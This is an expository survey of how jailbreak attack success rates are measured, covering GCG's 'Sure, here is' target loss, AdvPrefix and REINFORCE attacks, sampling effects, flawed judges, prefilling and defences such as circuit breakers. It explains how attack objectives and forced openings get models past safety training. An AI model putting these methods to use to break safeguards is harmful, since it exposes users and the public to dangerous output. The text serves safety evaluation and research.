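# Measuring How Well Language Models Resist Jailbreaks: Targets, Sampling and Forced Openings

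## What an attack success rate is and how it was first measured

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. To measure how well a model resists jailbreaks, testers try an attack on a set of harmful requests and report the share for which it obtained a harmful answer, called the attack success rate (ASR). Developers use the ASR to compare models or check a defence, and people who invent attacks use it to show that a new attack beats the old ones. The ASR depends on the model, but also on what the attack aims for, how many answers the tester draws for each request, and who or what decides that an answer is harmful.

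### From next tokens to refusals

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any text so far, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way (the upright bar means "given"):

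P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

If an opening has four tokens, and each has a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it, the whole opening has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66.

The answer a user gets depends on the rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle a given prompt always gets the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so answers to the same prompt vary. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1% at a temperature of 1, the unlikely token rises to about 9% at a temperature of 2 and drops to about 0.01% at 0.5. A temperature of zero corresponds to greedy decoding, which is rare in ordinary use. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues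 (2026) note in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that Ollama, a program for running open models, has a default temperature of 0.8.

Safety training acts on these same probabilities. Developers fine-tune the model on human or automated feedback about its answers. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) write in *HarmBench* that this often produces a "refusal mechanism", by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines. The training moves probability from opening tokens that comply to opening tokens that decline, but the compliant ones keep some probability because the formula that turns the model's internal scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. Nguyen and colleagues, who put each of 50 unaltered harmful requests to a model 100 times, suspect that safety training achieves "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

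### Requests, judges and rates

Besides a model and an attack, a test needs harmful requests. Three public sets are widely used. AdvBench, released with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings for the model to reproduce word for word. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve an image. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides 100 behaviours in ten categories and 100 harmless counterparts on the same topics, which help expose models that refuse too much. AdvBench was still in use in October 2026, when Nguyen and colleagues published experiments with 50 of its requests.

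A test also needs a judge to decide whether each answer counts as a success for the attack. The judge may be a person, a second language model with grading instructions, or a rule, such as counting an answer as a success if it contains none of the stock refusal phrases. Judges make mistakes, sometimes a great many, but for now we assume the judge is always right.

The attack success rate is the fraction of requests in the test set for which the judge rules the attack a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name sounds like the share of attacks that succeed, while papers generally report the share of goals that the attacker reached, and each goal may have taken many attempts.

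Suppose a tester draws ten answers to each of two requests. The model gives a harmful answer five times to one request and never to the other. The attack success rate is 25% if it measures the share of all twenty answers that are harmful, and 50% if it measures the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer. A tester who drew only one answer per request would report either 0% or 50%, depending on chance, and would average 25% over many repetitions.

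The rate with one answer per request is the one-try rate, or ASR@1. The any-of-K rate, or ASR@K, counts a request as broken when at least one of K answers is harmful. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes an average over attempts, an any-of-N rate, and an "ensemble" rate, which counts a request as broken if any of several variants of the attack works. Few papers draw these distinctions so carefully, and there is no standard vocabulary. Chouldechova and colleagues found that two well-known papers used the label "Top-1" for different quantities. One used it for the share of requests that at least one variant of an attack broke, and the other for the success rate of the single best variant over the whole test set.

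How far apart can the one-try rate and the any-of-K rate be? For a single prompt the arithmetic is simple. Let p be the probability that one sampled answer is harmful. The probability that an answer is harmless is then 1 − p, the probability that K independent answers are all harmless is (1 − p)^K, and the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 100, that gives 1 − 0.99^100 = 1 − 0.366, or about 63%. Ten tries give just under 10%, and five hundred give more than 99%. The prompt and the model are the same in all three cases, so the increase comes only from the number of tries.

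The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that p is constant. Nguyen and colleagues, who work a similar example with 90 tries, caution that it may not describe attacks that revise the prompt after each answer, or sets of requests that differ in difficulty. If the requests in a test set differ in difficulty, the one-try ASR of the whole set therefore cannot be used as p.

An estimand is the underlying quantity that a measured rate is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this statistical term to jailbreaks. It is useful here because 1% and 63% are both correct figures for the same prompt and model, where 1% is the success rate for a user who asks once and 63% is the rate for a user who asks a hundred times and keeps the worst answer.

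### GCG and the protocol of 2023

Much of the way the field measures ASR goes back to one attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published by Zou and colleagues in July 2023. Most earlier jailbreaks took human effort and ingenuity to write, and automatic methods had done poorly against models with safety training. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string of tokens, often gibberish, chosen by a search program. The program uses the model's gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to small changes in the input, to shortlist promising replacements for tokens in the string. It tries a batch of them, keeps the best, and repeats. This requires access to the model's weights, so the search itself runs on open models.

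"Best" needs a definition, and this is where the target opening comes in. GCG looks for the string that minimises

loss = −log P(target opening | prompt)

where the target opening is "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. If the model is certain to begin that way, the loss is 0. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and at 0.01 it is 4.6 (with natural logarithms).

Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer as the target but saw two drawbacks. A request has many possible harmful answers, and the model may be unlikely to write the one chosen. A fixed answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a string that works on many. An affirmative opening avoids both problems, and people who wrote jailbreaks by hand already knew that it helped. Zou and colleagues' intuition was that making this opening the most likely response puts the model in a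 "state" from which it will probably go on to the harmful content. They made the opening repeat the request because a string that only made "Sure" more likely might do so by changing the subject, for instance with an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke.

GCG reached an ASR of 99% on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open models from 2023, when it optimised a separate string for each of 100 harmful instructions. AutoPrompt, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, reached 95% and 45%. A single GCG string optimised on 25 instructions succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat on 84% of 100 new ones, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. Strings optimised on open models also worked on commercial models whose weights were not public. Across 388 instructions, the highest ASRs in the comparison were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for PaLM-2, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2.

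Those last four figures do not all measure the same thing, so they are not a reliable ranking of the models. All four are ensemble rates, which count an instruction as broken if any of four strings worked (three short ones and a long one made by joining them). For GPT-4, the best single string had reached 34.5%. Zou and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the GPT and Claude models and took one answer per prompt. They sampled from PaLM-2 at its default settings, because that produced more harmful answers, and counted a success if any of eight answers was harmful. If the eight-answer rule applied to every string, an instruction had up to 32 chances against PaLM-2 and four against GPT-4. The paper states all this, but the percentages in the table do not show it.

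The protocol that spread was simpler. It used one target opening, generated one answer by greedy decoding, and judged that answer once. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues followed earlier work and assumed greedy decoding for efficiency. JailbreakBench stores an affirmative target with each of its 100 behaviours and runs every model at temperature zero for reproducibility. In March 2025, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, by Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, still described greedy decoding as the dominant set-up.

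Judging a single greedy answer made sense because the answer is easy to reproduce and judging it takes little computation. Most of the computation goes into the search for a successful prompt. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes through the model for one request when GCG runs with its default settings. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) calculated that the one answer at the end of a GCG run accounts for less than 0.01% of the computation. They also reviewed the common attacks and found none that drew several answers from the same prompt.

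No shared protocol made numbers comparable across papers, either. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a tester lets the model write could alone change the ASR by up to 30%, at least with judges that search for set phrases. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench used 150. In 2024, Chao and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-2-7B, again with a separate string for each request, and got an ASR of 3%, compared with 56% in the original paper. They attributed the difference mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

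### Splitting the harm over openings

GCG's loss measures how likely the model is to begin in a certain way. The attacker, and the tester too, cares about how likely it is to do harm. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, wrote down the objective that would capture this exactly: find the prompt that maximises the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers. Nobody can compute that sum, since the number of possible answers explodes with their length. But it can be rearranged. Sort the harmful answers by their first few tokens, and

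P(harm | prompt) = sum over all openings of P(opening | prompt) × P(harmful answer | prompt, opening)

Every answer has exactly one opening of a given length, so the sum leaves nothing out and counts nothing twice. It contains a term for "Sure, here is", a term for "Here", a term for "I can't", and so on through every possible beginning. (The term for "I can't" is usually tiny, though models do sometimes refuse and then comply.)

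GCG's loss covers only the first factor of one of these terms. It leaves out all the other openings and the second factor for its own opening, which is the probability of staying on the path. A model stays on the path if it goes on from a compliant opening to a complete harmful answer. It recovers if it turns back to a refusal or to harmless content after a compliant opening.

Two hypothetical prompts show how much this can matter. With prompt A, the model almost always produces the target opening but then nearly always avoids giving the harmful answer. With prompt B, it produces the opening less than half the time, but when it does, it usually goes on to give the harmful answer.

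| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target opening | 90% | 40% |
| Probability of staying on the path | 10% | 70% |
| Harm through this opening | 9% | 28% |
| GCG loss | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| At least one harmful answer in ten, through this opening | 61% | 96% |

A search that minimises the loss keeps prompt A and discards prompt B, although B does about three times as much harm. A's other openings can't make up the difference, because they share only the remaining 10% of its probability. Even if every one of them led to harm, A's total probability of harm would be 19%.

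Because the 2023 protocol uses greedy decoding, both prompts could easily score zero. Prompt A's opening has a total probability of 90%, so each of its tokens has a probability of at least 90%, and greedy decoding is certain to produce the opening. The tester then judges only one continuation, which will probably be harmless. For prompt B, suppose the other 60% of the probability is on refusals that all begin with the same word. That word is more likely than the first word of the target opening, so greedy decoding produces a refusal and the tester records a failure, even though more than one in four sampled answers to this prompt would be harmful.

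GCG assumes that the second factor is close to one, so that once the model has started, it will finish. This was often true of the models of 2023, but Zhu and colleagues found that it failed on newer ones, where a lower loss no longer brought more success. In the original GCG paper, too, the loss kept falling as the search went on, while the success rate on commercial models first rose and then declined. Zou and colleagues suspected that the strings had become too closely fitted to the open models they came from. This is a different fault from the one in the table, but in both cases a low loss does not guarantee a successful attack.

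### The precedent of image classifiers

Computer vision researchers had faced a similar problem with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. From about 2013 on, they proposed one defence after another, tested each against existing attacks, and reported that it worked.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them worked by obfuscating gradients. Attacks followed the gradient to find adversarial examples, and these defences made it useless by using steps that have no gradient, randomness, or very long chains of computation. The adversarial examples still existed. Using methods that restored or replaced the gradient, they broke six of the seven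 defences completely and one partially, leaving six with an accuracy under attack of less than 10%.

The paper lists symptoms of the problem. One is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none. This matters for testing language models because drawing more answers from an unchanged prompt is a similar kind of random search.

Testing improved after that but was still inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen later defences. The designers of nearly all of them had tried purpose-built attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen using only known tools. One recurring fault was what they call an inconsistent loss function, a poor stand-in for the attacker's success, so an attack can fail even if the search finds the loss's best possible value. GCG's loss is inconsistent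 in this sense. It reaches its minimum, zero, when the model always produces the target opening, but the model can do that and then refuse every time. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) drew the same parallel and called for objectives closer to actual success, while granting that a fully consistent loss may be out of reach for models that generate text.

The problem of adversarial images remains unsolved. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews past defences and finds none that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

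With jailbreaks too, a weak attack makes a model look robust. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that one successful attack shows that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. If the judge is right, a measured ASR is a lower bound on what a better attack could achieve, so a low ASR is weak evidence of safety. Zou and colleagues were wary of their own 2.1% for Claude 2 for similar reasons. Their strings came from Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT's answers, so they could be expected to transfer better to OpenAI's models than to Anthropic's. A filter in Claude's chat interface also seemed to be blocking some requests before they reached the model.

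JailbreakBench (Chao et al., 2024) tested four attacks on Llama-2-7B with the same 100 requests and the same judge. A popular hand-written template and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, both had a success rate of 0%. GCG scored 3%. The fourth attack, which combined a hand-tuned template with a random search for added text, scored 90%.

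## Aiming for one fixed opening or for several

GCG's loss covers a single opening and ignores what the model writes after it. In December 2024, Zhu and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland measured how much this weakens an attack and proposed a replacement called AdvPrefix. They criticized the standard opening, "Sure, here is" followed by the request, for two reasons. First, the model can write those words and still not give a harmful answer. Second, the wording is unnatural for some models. Llama-3, for instance, usually begins with "Here" rather than "Sure", so part of the search goes into changing the model's style. If the search fails at that, the tester records the failure as resistance to harm.

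### What models wrote after "Sure, here is"

Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the standard opening on 50 harmful requests against four open models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2). They labelled the 800 resulting answers, 200 per model, by hand. An answer counted as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. They sorted the failures into direct refusals; incomplete answers, which stop after the opening or turn into a disclaimer; and unfaithful answers, which continue but don't give the attacker what the request asked for. When asked about planting a bomb on a plane, for example, one model gave mock gardening advice.

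Roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each of the four models, but in different ways. Llama-2, from 2023, mostly refused; 24% of its answers were unfaithful and none were incomplete. Gemma-2, from 2024, rarely refused. It usually wrote the targeted opening and then gave an incomplete or unfaithful answer. A tester who counted only refusals would call Gemma-2 far weaker than Llama-2, although the attacks failed about equally often on both.

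The researchers then grouped the attacks by the loss GCG had reached to see whether attacks with lower loss succeeded more often. As the loss fell, direct refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful answers replaced them, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

To test whether GCG had failed to lower the loss enough, Zhu and colleagues wrote the standard opening into the model's answer themselves and let the model continue, which brings the loss to zero without any search. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG, because incomplete and unfaithful answers were still common.

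That is good evidence for the first criticism, with one qualification. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than a thousand GCG suffixes on Gemma-2 and found that many of them raise the success rate even when the tester has already forced a compliant opening. Whether the model continues to comply therefore depends on the prompt as well as the opening, so forcing an opening after a plain request can understate the success rate of a full attack.

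The evidence for the second criticism is weaker. When Zhu and colleagues replaced "Sure, here is" with "Here is" and reran GCG on Llama-3, the loss was consistently lower, but the success rate stayed the same or rose only slightly. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reports no improvement from replacing "Sure" with other affirmative first words. A more natural first word makes the search easier but has little effect on the rest of the response.

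### Four judges against the hand labels

Zhu and colleagues also used the 800 labels to test the judges. They compared the HarmBench and JailbreakBench judges with StrongREJECT (which scores how much an answer actually helps with the request) and with a judge of their own. Their judge was Llama-3.1-70B, instructed to check that an answer was complete and faithful, and to reason before deciding.

| Judge | Agreement with hand labels, average of four models | Agreement on Gemma-2 |
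|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 86.6% | 76.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 77.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 89.3% | 82.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 91.8% | 86.0% |

These figures make the judges look better than they are. Only about 10% of the Gemma-2 answers were real successes, so a judge that called every answer a failure would have agreed with the labels about 90% of the time, more often than any of the four judges did. The existing judges rated too many answers as harmful. On Gemma-2, their estimates of the success rate reached nearly 40%, compared with a true rate of about 10%.

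The judges' errors came from incomplete and unfaithful answers, and none of the judges counted a direct refusal as a success. All three existing judges labeled the gardening advice harmful, and those of HarmBench and JailbreakBench did the same for an answer that consisted only of the opening sentence. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the developers of these judges had worked with older models, whose answers were mostly either plain refusals or plainly harmful. A judge with this weakness hides the fault in GCG's loss, because it counts the attack as a success whenever the model says "Sure" and then avoids the task.

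### Adding up the probabilities of several openings

AdvPrefix still aims for openings, but it allows more than one. It looks for the prompt that minimises

loss = −log Σ P(opening | prompt)

where the sum runs over a chosen set of openings. An answer can begin in only one way, so the sum is the probability that the answer begins with any one of them. The set must not include an opening that is itself the start of another. Every answer that begins "Here is a guide" also begins "Here is", and the sum would count it twice.

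The formula adds the probabilities before taking the logarithm, and this order matters. Suppose the set has two openings, "Here is a guide" and "Here is a comprehensive guide". One prompt gives the first opening a probability of 80% and the second 0.01%. Another prompt gives each opening 30%. The first prompt is better for the attacker because its total probability is about 80%, against 60% for the second, and the formula correctly gives it the lower loss, 0.22 against 0.51. If the attacker instead took the logarithm of each probability and added the results, the losses would be 9.4 and 2.4, and the search would keep the second prompt, which is worse. Adding the logarithms penalises a prompt for every opening it makes unlikely, even though one likely opening is enough.

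With a single opening in the set, the formula reduces to GCG's loss. The total probability of harm is a sum over all openings, and a larger set covers more of its terms, but the formula still doesn't measure whether the model goes on to produce harmful content after an opening. AdvPrefix addresses this by using two criteria to choose the openings.

The first favours openings that the model continues into a complete and faithful harmful answer. The method estimates this by forcing each candidate opening, sampling 25 continuations and having the judge score them. The finished attack prompt doesn't exist yet at this stage, so the method uses a simple hand-made prompt as a stand-in. Zhu and colleagues found that success with the stand-in correlated with the attack's eventual success across the four models and 50 requests.

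The second criterion favours openings that the model is fairly likely to produce before the search starts. The two criteria often conflict, because a long opening leads the model further into the harmful answer but is less probable than a short one. AdvPrefix combines both in a weighted score and picks openings separately for each model and request.

### Better openings, and more of them

Zhu and colleagues used the chosen openings in GCG and left the rest of the attack unchanged. They tested one chosen opening and sets of four, first with GCG adding text to the request, as it usually does, and then with GCG searching for the whole prompt from scratch. The table's first three result columns give the success rate with a shorter and a longer piece of added text.

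| Model | Standard opening | One chosen opening | Four chosen openings | Whole prompt, standard opening | Whole prompt, one chosen opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13% / 26% | 24% / 39% | 26% / 38% | 42% | 73% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13% / 16% | 55% / 70% | 54% / 70% | 14% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 17% / 17% | 45% / 54% | 60% / 61% | 47% | 59% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 11% / 10% | 42% / 51% | 40% / 53% | 7% | 51% |

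The paper's headline result, a rise from 14% to 80% on Llama-3, comes from the whole-prompt test and used one chosen opening. The gain therefore did not come from having several targets.

Across the four models and both lengths of added text, replacing the standard opening with one chosen opening raised the success rate by an average of 32 percentage points. Going from one chosen opening to four added another 3. Each success rate behind these averages comes from 50 requests with four runs each, so chance can easily produce a difference of five points. In three of the eight comparisons, the set of four did slightly worse than the single opening. Using four openings clearly helped only on Llama-3.1, by 15 points with the shorter text and 7.5 with the longer.

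The kinds of failure changed as the two criticisms predict, though not in every case. With the shorter text and one chosen opening, incomplete answers on the three newer models fell from about 20% to about 5%, and direct refusals on Llama-3 fell from 46% to 24%. On Gemma-2, unfaithful answers fell from 68% to 35%, but direct refusals rose from 4% to 17%. On Llama-3.1, unfaithful answers rose from 18% to 33%, so the new openings mostly replaced refusals with a mixture of successes and unfaithful answers.

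The effect of longer added text is perhaps the best evidence that the standard opening was a poor target. Longer text lets the search reach a lower loss. On the newer models, it barely changed the success rate with the standard opening but raised it by 9 to 15 points with one chosen opening.

The gain also carried over to a second attack, AutoDAN, which builds more readable prompts. AutoDAN's success rate rose from 5% to 78% on Llama-3 and from 51% to 60% on Llama-3.1.

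### How much of the gain came from the judge

The same judge helped to choose the openings and scored the final answers, so the selection will also favour openings that produce answers the judge mistakenly scores highly. Zhu and colleagues therefore scored the whole-prompt results again with the three other judges. The chosen openings scored higher than the standard one on every model with every judge, so the direction of the result is reliable, but its size is less certain. On Llama-3, the gain was 65 points with their own judge, 70 with StrongREJECT and 44 with the JailbreakBench judge, where the standard opening already scored 38%. On Llama-3.1, the gain was only 6 points with the JailbreakBench judge.

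The other judges are an imperfect check because they over-counted incomplete and unfaithful answers. The hand labels cover only answers to the standard attack, so the scores for the new openings come only from automatic judges. Another automatic judge compared the attacked model's answers with those of a model without safety restrictions. It rated the attacked model's answer better about 10% of the time with the standard opening and 30% to 50% of the time with the chosen openings. Zhu and colleagues say none of the answers contained materially harmful information that isn't available elsewhere on the internet.

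The method evaluated candidate openings on sampled continuations, but the final answers used greedy decoding, so the table does not show how often sampled answers would be harmful. The 50 requests came from AdvBench, with some sensitive subjects left out, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters.

A test by other researchers supports the main finding. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) generated AdvPrefix openings for Llama-3 and ran GCG on 200 HarmBench requests, using HarmBench's judge. The success rate rose from 35% with the standard opening to 70% with the AdvPrefix openings. The standard opening did much better here than in the original experiment, but a better target again made a large difference without any change to the search.

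### Replacing the target with judged answers

Geisler and colleagues mainly wanted to eliminate fixed targets. Their attack maximises the average score that a judge would give the model's answers. If the score is an accurate probability that the answer is harmful, this average equals the total probability of harm. They use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method published in 1992, to estimate from a few samples how to increase the average.

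At each step, the attack collects some answers to the current prompt and has the judge score them between 0 and 1. Every answer then gets a weight:

weight = its own score − average score of the other answers

The search changes the prompt to make answers with positive weights more probable and answers with negative weights less probable. Suppose three answers score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Each answer's weight is its score minus the average of the other two, so the first has a weight of 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, and the others have weights of −0.3 and −0.45. The next prompt should make the first answer more probable, whatever words it begins with, so the target depends on what this model writes.

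At the start, every sampled answer is a refusal and scores close to zero, so plain sampling gives the method no useful signal. Geisler and colleagues therefore put up to four answers in the pool: the standard affirmative opening, one random sample, the greedy answer and, once the model has produced a harmful answer, the most probable harmful one so far. GCG's original loss is the special case in which the pool always contains only the standard opening and the judge always gives it the maximum score.

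They tried the new objective with GCG and with projected gradient descent (PGD), another search that uses the model's gradients. The table gives the success rates on the 200 HarmBench requests.

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, judged answers | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, judged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama-2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
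| Llama-3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The objective helped in all ten comparisons, though on Llama-3 the GCG version did only slightly better than a well-chosen fixed opening (73% against 70%). Starting the pool with an AdvPrefix opening instead of the standard one raised the GCG version's result to 81%, so the two approaches complement each other.

Each step of the new attacks takes roughly two to eleven times as long as a step of ordinary GCG, depending on how long and how harmful the answers are. The new attacks still beat ordinary GCG on Llama-3 for most running times.

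Geisler and colleagues also added the components one at a time on Llama-3. A random sample made almost no difference. Including the harmful answer found so far raised the success rate to 56%, and adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%. The final test scores only the greedy answer, so some of the last gain may come from optimising the same answer that is scored. The researchers say they avoided, as far as possible, design choices that help only because of greedy scoring, and they list the reliance on greedy answers as a limitation.

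The larger risk is that the search exploits the judge's errors. The GCG experiment can't reveal this, because the same judge guided the search and scored the result. In the PGD runs, a smaller judge guided the search and HarmBench's main judge scored the result, so their verdicts can be compared. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the success rate was 96% according to the smaller judge and 70% according to the main judge, based on answers of the same length. With the fixed opening, where no judge guided the search, the rates were 66% and 58%. Averaged over the five models, the smaller judge's success rate was about 3 points higher than the main judge's with the fixed opening, and about 13 points higher when the search used the smaller judge's scores. Part of this gap closed when the main judge was given longer answers.

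Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic errors in randomly chosen examples of successful attacks, but some of these examples are doubtful. In one, the model responds to a request for help with pirated downloads by advising the reader to avoid copyrighted content. Zhu and colleagues would presumably call this response unfaithful, and they found that some judges, including HarmBench's, were too lenient towards such responses.

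### Targets that change during the search

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas. The attack samples a batch of answers to the current prompt and has a judge pick the best. It then aims for the beginning of that answer for a few steps before sampling again. The targets are always words that the model has just produced, so they are never very improbable. They may be half-refusals early on, but they become more harmful as the prompt improves.

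They tested this on 40 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, including recent ones such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and report a success rate of 100% on every model. They set no limit on the number of rounds. Most requests took few rounds, with an average of about 14, but the hardest took 926. They also counted a request as broken if any answer during the attack passed the judge. The 100% rate therefore means that the attack eventually succeeded on every request, and it isn't comparable with a rate from one greedy answer.

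Xiu and colleagues also compared attacks on four older models, with each attack limited to 300 search steps. Their own attack averaged 98.8%, REINFORCE 52.5%, AdvPrefix 29% and ordinary GCG 27.5% (the paper prints 25.5%, but its figures for the four models average 27.5%). On Llama-3, AdvPrefix did worse than ordinary GCG, with 25% against 42%, the reverse of what both Zhu and colleagues and Geisler and colleagues had found.

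A smaller budget may be the reason. The original AdvPrefix experiments allowed 1,000 steps, and specific openings that lead well into the answer can take longer to produce. But the judge and the test requests also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the budget. It does show that whether one opening is better than another depends on the search used to produce it.

The judging in this study also calls for caution. GPT-4o both chose the targets and scored the outcomes on harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and absence of refusal. Harmfulness has a weight of 0.4 and the other four 0.15 each, and an answer passes at 0.6. An answer with the lowest possible score for harmfulness and full marks for the rest therefore counts as a successful jailbreak. Xiu and colleagues say that their spot checks agreed with the scores, and they applied the same rule to every attack.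 However, an attack that optimises for this score could benefit most from its flaws.

Other results also suggest that newer models appear to comply more often than they help. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, for their October 2026 paper. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests according to a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, 24% according to a fine-tuned classifier, and 28% according to a language model with StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers point out that disagreement alone doesn't prove which judge is wrong. But this pattern is what one would expect if many answers contain neither a refusal nor real help.

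Similar problems arise outside jailbreaking. Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, used GCG to make models accept a false statement in a document, such as that the BBC develops macOS. They had to read each answer in full because models often named the planted answer and then rejected it. Added text that worked for one question also did not make models apply the false statement to related questions unless the objective included such questions.

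### Defences that fit a known attack

If most attacks aim for the same opening, a developer can lower the measured success rate by training against that opening alone. Suppose a prompt leads a model to the standard opening 50% of the time and to other compliant openings 30% of the time, and that the model goes on to produce harmful content in 60% of cases after either. The probability of harm is 48%. The developer then trains the model to recover from the standard opening, so that only 5% of those cases end in harm. Harm through that opening falls from 30% to 2.5%, a twelvefold improvement on a test that measures only that opening. The total probability of harm is still 20.5%, and an attacker can raise it again by aiming for the other openings.

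Zhu and colleagues suspected that developers had used the well-known openings to train the newer models in their study, either to stop the models from producing them or to teach the models to correct themselves afterwards. The large gains from unfamiliar openings fit this explanation but do not prove it.

Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2, a model with 7 billion parameters, specifically to withstand GCG, and in their HarmBench tests GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests. The protection seemed narrow even in those tests, where PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests and a related method that explores a tree of rewritten requests succeeded on 61%.

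Andriushchenko and colleagues then adapted their attack to R2D2. Their usual prompt template succeeded on 8% of 50 AdvBench requests, and on 12% when they added a search for text that makes "Sure" more likely as the first word of the reply. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts in which a request is followed by odd added text. A prompt that instead showed the model an example to imitate succeeded on 90%. Adding a search for text that favoured a different first word, suited to the new prompt, raised the rate to 100%.

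These figures come from different requests and a different judge than the 6%, but the rise from 8% to 90% occurred within one study. The form of the prompt caused that rise, and the new target word and the search together added the last 10 points. R2D2 is therefore an example of a defence fitted to a known attack as a whole, and only in small part to the attack's target opening.

Geisler and colleagues tested the effect of the target more cleanly. They used the same search method, GCG, to attack Llama-3 with and without circuit breakers, a 2024 defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The table shows the success rate for each target.

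| Aim of the search | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard opening | 35% | 2% |
| AdvPrefix opening | 70% | 14% |
| Judged answers, starting from the standard opening | 73% | 23% |
| Judged answers, starting from an AdvPrefix opening | 81% | 48% |

The defence stopped the standard attack on nearly every request, but the strongest attack in the table still succeeded on almost half. The circuit breakers helped, since every rate in the second column is well below the rate beside it, but much less than the 2% suggests. It is less certain how useful the harmful answers were, because the defended model often began to stutter late in its answers.

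## Forcing the opening and seeing whether the model continues

The attacks described so far had to get the model to produce a compliant opening. Prefilling skips that step by writing the opening into the model's answer and letting the model continue. In the usual test, the tester takes a compliant answer to each harmful request, fixes its first t tokens as the forced opening, generates the rest, and records whether the model continues the harmful answer or recovers. Repeating this with longer openings gives a curve of harmful completions, or of recoveries, against t.

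Forcing an opening sets P(opening | prompt) to 1 in the formula that splits the probability of harm over openings, which leaves only P(harmful answer | prompt, opening). The test therefore measures how often the model continues to a harmful answer after the opening, but not how easily a prompt can produce that opening. Suppose a model continues to a harmful answer after 57% of forced openings, but begins that way in only one of 10,000 answers to a plain request. A plain request will then get a harmful answer through that opening about 0.006% of the time. If an attack raises the probability of the opening to 50% and the model continues as often as before, the rate rises to 28.5%.

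### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues made the test prominent in June 2024 with *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a study of where in an answer safety training acts. They compared chat models with their base models, which have had no safety training, on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock refusals. The researchers then forced refusal openings on the base models, and the most effective opening cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Because a base model already continues a refusal once it has begun, safety training can make a model look safe by teaching it only the first few words.

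To see whether safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's answers, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write harmful answers to the same requests. At each position in these answers, they compared the chat model's next-token probabilities with those of its base model. The two differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. They call this shallow safety alignment. A model with deep safety alignment would go back to refusing even after a harmful start.

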